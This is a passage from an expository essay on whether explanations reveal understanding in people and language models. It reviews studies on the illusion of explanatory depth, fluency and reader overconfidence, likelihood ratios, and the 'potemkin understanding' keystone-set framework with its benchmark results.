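Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from overestimating how well they can explain something either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which university graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday ones. One explanation is that people's ratings reflect what they feel they ought to know, such as the laws of thermodynamics for a physics graduate.

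People may also count others' knowledge as their own. In experiments Wilson describes, participants claimed to understand invented phenomena better after reading that scientists understood them and that the knowledge was easy to get. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, easy access to answers from search engines and AI may strengthen the illusion in the same way.

### Explaining as a way to learn

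Explaining can show people how much they already understand, but it can also produce understanding, which complicates its use as a test. A student who explains a subject well may have understood it before starting or may have worked it out while explaining it.

In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues studied students who were learning mechanics from worked examples. The students talked aloud while reading the examples, then solved problems on their own. The four best solvers, who got 82% of the problems right, had made about 15 explanatory remarks per example while reading, such as saying why a force must point in a certain direction. The four weakest, who got 46% right, had made about three, and they seldom noticed when they had failed to understand something.

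With eight students and no intervention, the study couldn't show that explaining caused the better results, since stronger students may simply have more to say. In 1994 Chi and colleagues ran an experiment with eighth graders who read a text about the circulation of the blood. Fourteen had to explain each sentence to themselves after reading it, and ten read the text twice without being prompted to explain. Between a test before the reading and one after it, scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained and by 22 among those who reread. All the students who explained the most, unlike many of the others, arrived at the correct picture of the circulation, in which the blood makes one loop through the lungs and another through the rest of the body.

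The groups were small, and the last comparison has the same weakness as the 1989 study because the students who explained the most had chosen to do so. The difference between prompted and unprompted students is better evidence. Explaining a text to oneself seems to help because texts leave things out, and a reader who asks why each sentence is true has to fill in what is missing or at least notice it.

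Part of the benefit may come simply from producing words. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed people pairs of words linked by a rule, such as having the same meaning. Some participants read both words, for example "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply the second word. Those who supplied words later remembered them better than the first group remembered the words they had read, a result known as the *generation effect*. In 2007 Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies of the effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations.

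The generation effect is a benefit to memory and is different from understanding, since supplying "fast" takes very little thought. Because of the effect, a student who writes out an explanation will probably remember it better than one who only reads it.

Wilson's participants retained some of what they learned from explaining for at least a week. A language model learns from its own explanations differently, because its weights normally stay the same while people use it. An explanation can still help with the next question in the same conversation, because it remains in the text the model processes. But a new conversation starts from the same weights as before, so the explanation has no effect there unless some software gives the model the old text.

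### What the attempt would show in a model

People tend to feel they understand more than they can explain. Someone who tries to explain a zipper without knowing what happens inside it soon runs out of things to write. The explanation is visibly incomplete, and the person writing it is often the first to notice.

GPT-4o's problem with the ABAB poem was different, because it explained the rhyme scheme correctly but failed to apply it. If someone had asked it to rate its understanding before and after explaining the scheme, its correct explanation would have given it no reason to lower its rating. That procedure only tests whether people can explain something as well as they thought they could.

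Keil's reasons for the illusion also suggest that explaining should reveal less about a model's understanding than about a person's. People rarely explain how a toilet flushes and are unsure what a complete explanation looks like, while a model has been trained on many complete explanations. It can produce one with the right length, order and vocabulary even if it can't work out what happens when a part breaks.

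A wrong explanation may not reveal a gap in understanding either. The model that neatly justified "a sugar cube" as the answer to the riddle was like someone who confidently draws the bicycle chain around both wheels. The writer doesn't notice the mistake, and readers may not either.

Asking a model to explain something can still reveal a gap in its understanding. When the mechanism is obscure, the response may contain a contradiction, omit a step or be "I don't know." Reasoning models in particular often revise an answer when their steps are inconsistent. But people tend to get stuck explaining even ordinary objects, whereas models can usually explain them, so a model's successful explanation of one is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's.

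No published study appears to have put a language model through Rozenblit and Keil's full procedure of rating its understanding, explaining, answering a diagnostic question and rating itself again. The procedure would be easy to run, but the ratings would be hard to interpret. Models learn from text written by people, who often admit that they knew less than they thought, and that text probably includes the research on the illusion. A model might lower its second rating because a lower rating usually comes next in such an exchange. To check for this, researchers could have it copy out someone else's explanation before the second rating, as Meyers's control group did, or explain something unrelated. An unchanged rating would also be ambiguous, since it could come from a model that understands the device or from one that has failed to detect a mistake.

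The diagnostic question is more useful because a tester can score the answer and ignore the ratings. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's question about the air pump would need some changes, since a model may have read how pulling the handle fills the chamber. A tester could instead ask what would happen if the pump had no outlet valve and someone pulled the handle while the pump was attached to a half-full balloon. Air would flow from the balloon into the pump, and someone who understands the valve can work this out without having read about that case.

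## Why fluent explanations persuade the people who read them

Someone who asks a language model how an air pump works usually judges the answer just by reading it. They may then wrongly believe that they understand the pump, or that the model does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* distinguishes the first mistake, the illusion of explanatory depth, from the illusion that whoever gives an explanation understands the subject well and that the explanation is correct and complete.

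Readers can overestimate how much an explanation taught them without overestimating how much the explainer knows, and the reverse can also happen. A student may overestimate how much they learned from a physicist's lecture but be right that the physicist knows physics. An engineer may realize they learned nothing from a model's account of a pump but still overestimate how much the model knows about pumps.

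### Ease of reading

Some sentences are easier to read than others because the print is clearer, the words are familiar or one thought leads naturally to the next. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. It is an experience that smooth text usually produces in the reader, whereas "fluency" has so far referred to the text itself.

People treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true. *When numbers fail* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz presented statements in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people rated the easily readable statements as truer. People also treat ease as a sign that they have learned something, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute students' overconfidence partly to this habit. Students can reliably judge what they know from a practice test score, but often not from how easily they followed a lecture.

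### Overrating one's own understanding

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and three other psychologists tested how a lecturer's delivery affects what students learn and how much they expect to remember. They used two short videos of a lecturer. In one, the lecturer stood upright and made eye contact. In the other, the lecturer slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. Students who watched the polished version predicted they would recall more, but they did not learn significantly more. In a second experiment, students received a written script of the lecture to study after the video. Both groups studied it for about as long, with no significant difference, so there is no sign that the polished delivery made students stop studying too early.

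A later study by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the same combination. But Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that fluency can affect learning too, so a student who expects to remember more of a polished lecture may sometimes be right.

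The lecturer experiments varied the delivery and kept the content the same. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) varied the content instead. They made two videos about force, each just over two minutes long, with the same voice, the same drawing style and similarly simple language. The correct video explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that a golf ball stops rolling because of friction. The misleading one taught that a fast, heavy object has a lot of force stored in it, and that the ball stops when the force runs out. The researchers randomly assigned the videos to 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom had taken no physics in their last years of school. Each test question offered both correct answers and answers that fit the misconception.

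| Average score | Correct video | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.45, then 0.63 | 0.48, then 0.50 |
| Answers fitting the misconception, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.33, then 0.35 | 0.34, then 0.65 |
| Belief of having understood, after (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer expected students to find the misleading video more satisfying, because the idea of stored force fits everyday experience, but students were about equally satisfied with the misleading and accurate videos. The researchers' measure of belief combined ten statements, some about the students, such as whether they understood force and needed no further teaching, and some about the video, such as whether it was scientifically correct. The students who saw the misleading video probably overrated both their own understanding and the video, but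 a combined score can't show how much each error contributed.

People can also overrate how well they understand an AI system. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used to study the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a program's prediction of how likely each borrower was to default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk from an average of 32%. For instance, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

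The 107 online participants rated themselves 4.33 out of 7 on average before they saw the shading and 4.75 after. They then answered eight questions about what the program would predict for new borrowers and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A moderator supervised another 40 people, who rated themselves 4.60 and got 2.85 right on average. Writing out an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings, but the online group's ratings fell significantly only when participants saw their test results, from 4.63 to 3.64.

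The size of the overestimate is hard to judge, because a rating of 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others, which is different from being able to predict a borrower's risk. The explanations were also shaded tables, so fluent prose did not contribute to the result.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a user study in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations of its earlier answers. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, but the participants felt they had learned much more about GPT-4 than their predictions showed.

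### Overrating the explanation and its source

In 2008 Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes an explanation more satisfying. They used good and bad explanations of 18 findings from psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some readers saw versions of these explanations that also said brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that explains nothing further.

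The remarks about the brain led 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students to rate bad explanations higher. They did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the remarks.

The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of neuroscience and length. On a scale from −3 to 3, readers rated explanations with neuroscience 0.34 on average and those without it 0.11. They rated long explanations 0.34 and short ones 0.12, although the extra words added nothing of value. Readers also noticed quality, rating good explanations 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a difference about three times as large as that for either neuroscience or length. When other readers had to choose between a good and a bad explanation of the same finding,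 they generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but small. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less scientific training. In its classroom data from 887 biology and biochemistry students, the remark about the frontal lobe lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and hardly changed the rating of the bad one.

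These readers rated explanations, not the people who wrote them. Bennett and McLaughlin also found stronger effects when people rated their satisfaction or their own comprehension than when they judged how convincing something was. The neuroscience studies are therefore only indirect evidence on whether readers overrate the explainer. They do show that features with no explanatory value, such as added neuroscience, can make an explanation more appealing. A language model can easily supply other such features. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people preferred explanations that were longer, named more causes or gave the phenomenon an empty label.

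*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether readers overrate the model itself. The researchers asked 301 people to read explanations that language models gave for their answers and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The readers never saw these numbers.

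The researchers used AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia. The readers' confidence scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' internal information about which answers were wrong.

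Readers were also too confident on the multiple-choice questions, though the explanations may not be the only cause. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. A reader who expected the models to do as well as usual would have been too confident even without reading an explanation. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

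In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each opened with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and was either long, short or limited to that statement and the answer. More certain wording and longer explanations both made readers more confident. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. But the extra length did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, which had about nine words, and the statistical analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no real difference. Both scores were probably so low because the researchers had assigned the expressions of certainty without regard to the model's confidence.

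Most of these readers could not check the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time.

More recent findings are mixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study of unfaithful explanations, which misdescribe how a model reached its answer. When these explanations were shown on their own, people trusted the responses as much as responses with genuine explanations. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, so persuasive writing may not always make readers' judgment worse.

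Current models answer far more questions correctly than GPT-3.5 did, so a reader who trusts everything they write will be wrong less often, but the higher accuracy does not help the reader find the remaining errors.

Readers in these experiments weren't asked whether the model understood its subject. A person can trust a calculator's answer without thinking that the calculator understands arithmetic. But in the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum was troubled to find that even people who knew how his program ELIZA worked credited it with understanding them. ELIZA mostly turned its users' statements into questions and didn't explain anything, so this example shows only how readily people credit programs with understanding.

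### Is fluency a reasonable cue?

One could object that readers are right to pay attention to fluency, because few people can talk easily about tax law for an hour without having learned some. If listeners couldn't use such cues, they would have to test each speaker's knowledge.

Research on memory supports part of this objection. According to *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, people learn from experience how to interpret ease. Someone who found certain material difficult in the past can learn to treat difficulty, rather than ease, as a sign of having seen it before. If readers have learned to trust fluency from human speakers, that trust is reasonable as long as the speaker resembles those people.

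A language model doesn't resemble them in this respect, as the neat argument for "a sugar cube" as the riddle's answer showed. The low AUC in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment also suggests that the models' ordinary explanations differed little in ways that could have warned a reader.

Readers can use an explanation's wording when it reflects the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the data from their second experiment, keeping only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, since learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

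Making explanations harder to read is a less certain remedy. Some experiments suggest that difficulty makes people think more analytically, but *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* also cites several that cast doubt on this. Experience with models might instead teach readers to give fluency less weight, if they find out when a fluent answer was wrong. A programmer often finds out within seconds because the code fails to run, but someone who asks why an empire fell may never find out.

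## When a correct explanation is evidence of wider understanding

Suppose an expert checks a model's explanation sentence by sentence and finds it correct, so that fluency is no longer a concern. Most people would then reason roughly like this:

1. The model explained X correctly.
2. Those who explain X correctly can nearly always use X.
3. So the model can almost certainly use X.

The expert's check establishes the first premise. The argument's weak point is the second premise, where "those" is ambiguous. If it refers only to people, the premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the model is not a person. If it also covers models, the conclusion follows, but the premise needs evidence about models.

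### A rule learned from people

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from people. A researcher quoted in Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* says that for humans, "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text." Mancoridis and colleagues think that judging models by benchmarks relies on the same assumption, that a model with a high score has the abilities of a person with a high score.

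In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this kind of inference. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgments, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate.

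When people did become more confident, they were sometimes badly wrong. Those who saw a model correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality became more confident that it could also judge simple moral cases. Meta's Llama-2 70B answered the Hume question correctly but failed to say which of two narrators had done something clearly wrong: one who stuck a knife in a man's heart or one who took away a son's games for skipping school.

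In a smaller test, participants saw answers to questions about high-school chemistry and logical deduction without knowing whether they came from a person or a model. The more confident participants were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. The link between confidence and accuracy was less clear for models. Participants presumably applied the same expectations to both, and those expectations fitted people better. This is modest evidence, because the human answers came from only 15 people and the models are now old. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan attributes the difference to models not showing "patterns of expertise like people would". He adds that people may get better at judging models as they use them more.

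The second premise has exceptions among people too. Researchers in mathematics education distinguish a student's *concept definition*, the words that specify a concept, from their *concept image*, everything they associate with it. Asghari's *Surprises from mathematics education research* reviews a 2004 study by Barbara Edwards and Michael Ward of eight students in a course on group theory, a branch of abstract algebra. The students had to decide whether given objects satisfied written definitions that they had in front of them. Ward, a mathematician, lost a bet that students would have less trouble, or at least different trouble, with terms that have few everyday associations. Given a new kind of multiplication, students replaced it with something familiar, such as the school rule for multiplying out two brackets.

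Stevens's *Concept Image* describes a larger 1989 study in which Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus gave a questionnaire to 271 college students and 36 teachers. Some respondents correctly defined a function as a rule that pairs each element of one set with exactly one element of another, but did not use this definition when they judged examples. Common mistakes were insisting that a function must have an unbroken graph or a single formula. This happened less often among students on more demanding mathematics courses. In an earlier study by Vinner and David Tall, only four of the 18 students who attempted a formal definition of a limit got it right, and three of those four also applied it. Four students are too few to prove much, but the result fits the premise better than those of the other two studies.

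These exceptions mostly involve abstract definitions that students had recently seen or could read off a page. Almost anyone who can say which lines of an ABAB poem rhyme could supply a rhyme for one. Teachers also usually know when a student is reading aloud, and give less credit for it. A model's training data contains the definition of almost any standard term many times, so the model is often more like the student reading from the page.

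### How far a good explanation should raise confidence

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(good explanation if the speaker understands) / P(good explanation if the speaker doesn't)

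The numbers below are made up for illustration. A listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker understands. Of the speakers who understand, 95% would explain well. The two columns differ only in the percentage of speakers who don't understand but would still explain well.

| | 10% would explain well anyway | 90% would explain well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a good explanation | 9.5 | 1.06 |
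| Probability of understanding after a good explanation | 90% | 51% |
| Probability of understanding after a poor explanation | 5% | 33% |

In the left column, a good explanation shows almost conclusively that the speaker understands. In the right column, it is almost no evidence of understanding, even though speakers who understand are equally likely to explain well in both columns. So to judge whether a model's correct definition of haiku shows that it understands them, we need to know how often a model that didn't understand them would also define them correctly. A poor explanation is still informative in the right column, because even speakers who don't understand rarely give one.

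Nobody knows the true percentage for models, and it must vary by topic. But if nearly all definitions are correct, a correct one can raise the probability that a model understands only slightly. In the experiments of Mancoridis and colleagues, models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. If a tester starts out thinking a model has a 50% chance of understanding a concept, a correct definition can raise that to at most 53% (50% divided by 0.942), even if every model that understands a concept defines it correctly. This limit applies to well-known concepts like the ones in those experiments. A correct explanation of something obscure, which models often get wrong, could be much stronger evidence.

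Asking for more explanations of the same kind adds little evidence. Ten good explanations with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would raise the probability from 50% to about 63% if they were independent. The increase would be smaller in practice, because a model that can reproduce one textbook paragraph on haiku can probably reproduce the others.

### Keystone sets

The most convincing test would be one that nobody could pass without understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues define such a test formally. They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting objects, so "haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems, whereas "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is only a fact. Let *X* be all the strings of text that are relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function

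*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

which assigns 1 to every string it counts as valid and 0 to every other string. There is one correct interpretation, *f*\*. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have and *L* the set that language models can have.

A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must equal *f*\*, so no person who misunderstands the concept would get every question in the set right. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but differs from it somewhere else. Each string on which it differs is a *potemkin*, named after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

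Haiku are a simple example. Mancoridis and colleagues define a haiku as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables, and mention that someone might wrongly believe the pattern is 5-8-5. Suppose the only other mistakes people make are accepting any three lines with 17 syllables in total and accepting any three-line poem. Suppose also that a model follows the correct rule except that it rejects every poem that mentions snow.

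| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | Frog poem, 5-7-5 | Frog poem, 6-6-5 | Snow poem, 5-7-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | valid | not valid | valid |
| 5-8-5 (human) | not valid | not valid | not valid | not valid |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables (human) | not valid | valid | valid | valid |
| Any three-line poem (human) | not valid | valid | valid | valid |
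| 5-7-5 unless the poem mentions snow (model) | valid | valid | not valid | not valid |

The two frog poems together form a keystone set for people, but neither is enough alone. Anyone who thinks the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 will wrongly reject the 5-7-5 poem, and anyone with either of the other two human misreadings will wrongly accept the 6-6-5 poem. The definition is a keystone set by itself, because all three misreadings conflict with it.

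The model with the snow exception passes both tests and then rejects a valid haiku about snow. That rejection is a potemkin. A person who believed that haiku can't mention snow would say so when asked what a haiku is. But this framework treats an interpretation as only a list of verdicts, and it doesn't require the verdict on the definition to be consistent with the verdicts on the poems.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if *L* = *H*, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. Without an assumption like this, a score supports a much narrower prediction. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an American AP exam should get about 95% on another random sample from the same exam. That doesn't guarantee success on other kinds of tasks, which are mostly what people use models for.

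### Whether models must err as people do

A test is valid for models if *L* and *H* are equal, but it can also be valid when they differ. Suppose a model can have only the correct interpretation of haiku or one that rejects every poem about an animal. No person would misunderstand haiku that way, so *L* and *H* differ. The keystone set still works, because a model with the wrong interpretation would reject the 5-7-5 frog poem. A test is valid for models as long as every wrong interpretation in *L* leads to at least one wrong answer.

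This weaker condition matters because the stronger one almost certainly fails. *L* covers every possible language model, and a developer could train one to reject poems about snow. That would make *L* different from *H*, but it would be no reason to distrust a test of some other model. Someone testing a single model needs to consider only the ways that model might go wrong.

But nobody has a list of those ways. Adding the snow poem to the test catches the exception for snow, but the model might have an exception for rain instead. If the exception could be for any word, the test poems would together have to contain every word. Exams for people can be short because, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue, people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who believes a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables gets every haiku wrong in the same way.

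It is also hard to show that a set of questions is a keystone set, even when people are the ones being tested. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams, and that the framework offers no way to prove that a set of questions is sufficient. The definition of a function was not a keystone set for the students who gave it and then ignored it, which supports this objection. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may not be enough, and also analyse larger sets that include questions about examples.

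The post also points out that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks as the models. They argue from examples instead that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes. That is easy to believe for ABAB rhymes, but it would be better to have human data for some of the less familiar concepts they tested, such as a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium in game theory.

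The definition of potemkin understanding also makes no allowance for carelessness. An interpretation that differs from *f*\* on a single string is not *f*\*, so a model that judges a million poems correctly and miscounts the syllables in one has potemkin understanding of haiku. If the same standard applied to people, then for any poem, *H* would include an interpretation that is correct except for a slip on that poem, and no short test could be a keystone set. The framework works for people only if one ignores their slips. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this kind of double standard using Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means measuring other minds or machines against an inflated picture of human ability.

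A model may also accept a poem once and reject it the next time, because the software picks tokens partly at random. A function that assigns each string one fixed verdict can't represent that. In their experiments, Mancoridis and colleagues use a less strict measure, the rate at which models make mistakes after giving a correct definition.

### What a failure proves

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose human-like knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when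 a student without competence does well in an exam by cheating, or a competent student panics and does badly.

Researchers often warn that a model may score well without being competent, but they seldom add that a competent model may score badly. Millière and Rathkopf regard this asymmetry as a sign of anthropocentric bias unless someone can justify it. They describe several ways a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

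A task may require something beyond the understanding it is meant to test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", both by asking them which sentence was better and by checking which one they assigned the higher probability. The probabilities often showed more grammatical competence than the answers did. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't answer in the format of a test about characters' false beliefs may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

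Comparisons with people can be unequal too. In one study, people beat models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation to solve the problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a sentence for a variable number of internal steps. Given a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars, the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights were the same throughout, so its first answer didn't show that it lacked the ability.

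Finally, one process can interfere with another. Small networks that learn a general method for a type of addition may still make mistakes for a while because memorised answers interfere with it. Similar interference might explain GPT-4o's "soft" in the ABAB poem, but nobody seems to have traced how the model produced the word.

With enough ingenuity, one could excuse any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf limit the excuse by asking what caused the failure. It counts against competence only if the cause lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes. Applying this criterion strictly requires looking inside the model, but a tester can partly apply it by changing the conditions and keeping the concept the same. For example, a model might misjudge haiku because it is bad at counting syllables, which its tokens don't mark. The tester could write the syllable count beside each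 line and ask again. If the model still rejects the snow poem, counting syllables was not the problem.

Such a check raises the likelihood ratio, making a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the competence. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a model without the competence would fail a question 90% of the time, and one with it would fail 20% of the time because of distractions. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a failure would lower the probability of competence from 50% to 18%. If better conditions reduced the competent model's failure rate to 2%, a failure would lower the probability of competence to about 2%.

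Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success because it works differently from a person. A model that adds numbers by a method no human uses can still be competent at addition, as long as the method is general, unlike a lookup table of memorised sums. The keystone framework is compatible with this view because an interpretation records only which strings a system accepts, not how it decides, so a model could reach *f*\* by a method completely unlike a person's.

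Whether competence or performance matters more depends on who is asking. A researcher studying what models can learn has good reason to give them examples, extra time and syllable counts, but a doctor who relies on a model's answers needs them to be right under the conditions of the clinic.

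## Experiments in which models explain a concept and then apply it

A correct definition is weak evidence of understanding if models often define concepts they can't use. Researchers have tested how often this happens by asking models to explain a concept and then apply it. In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models this way: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

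### Defining 32 concepts and using them

The models had to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary devices, such as haiku, slant rhyme and accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants). Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. They accepted a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, only if it gave both the rhyme scheme and the metre. About 211 definitions (94.2%) were correct.

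Each model then had to classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts.

| Task | Literary devices | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: say whether an example fits the concept | Examples by the researchers and from recent poetry competitions | Examples by economics PhD students | 40 posts from the forum Reddit, with labels by psychologists |
| Generate: write an example that meets extra conditions | Text with a set theme, form and word; the researchers graded it | A game with set numerical features; a program graded it | Text that shows two biases but not a third; psychologists graded it |
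| Edit: change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it | A text with key words missing; the researchers graded the result | A complete game; a program graded the result | A Reddit post that needs one more line; psychologists graded the result |

The researchers defined the *potemkin rate* as the proportion of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

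### What the rates mean

The 0.55 for classifying is double the models' actual error rate, which was about 27%. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate for this task to make 1 stand for guessing. The other two rates are not doubled, so models failed on 40% of the generating and editing tasks. One version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

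The paper doubles the error rate because, if a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, half of its guesses will be right, so twice its error rate is the proportion of questions on which it guessed. But a model can also be wrong without guessing, like the imaginary one that rejects every haiku about snow. Readers can also easily take the doubled figure to mean that the models failed more often than they succeeded, especially since the paper describes all three rates as percentages of wrong answers.

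The rates also differ greatly between the three fields. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models and without the doubling.

| Task | Literary devices | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generate | 40% | 71% | 16% |
| Edit | 34% | 42% | 29% |

In game theory, models did best at recognising examples and worst at writing them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. If the errors came from a general inability to apply definitions, we would expect a more even pattern.

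The extra conditions probably explain much of the difference. One game-theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse), and sometimes no number could appear twice. A model that understands Pareto optimality can easily fail such a prompt by repeating one number. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task. The literary prompts combined three conditions at random, so a model might have to write a haiku about anger that contains the word "nectar" and starts every sentence with a verb. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, because 630 of the 791 graded edits were to games.

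### Doubtful labels and missing human scores

Some of the answers counted as correct are open to dispute. In one of the Reddit posts, a young man writes that his girlfriend never shows him her phone and that he keeps thinking he isn't good enough for her. The researchers hired psychologists through a freelance website to judge whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives. Three psychologists judged each post, and the majority's answer counted as correct, even if the vote was two to one. A model that disagrees with the majority may have misunderstood the bias, or it may have read the post in another reasonable way. The models had their highest classification error rate on these posts.

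A more basic problem is the lack of human scores on these tasks. If people who correctly define a mixed-strategy equilibrium also struggle to design a game in which one player picks the first action exactly 30% of the time, the models' failures at that task aren't potemkins.

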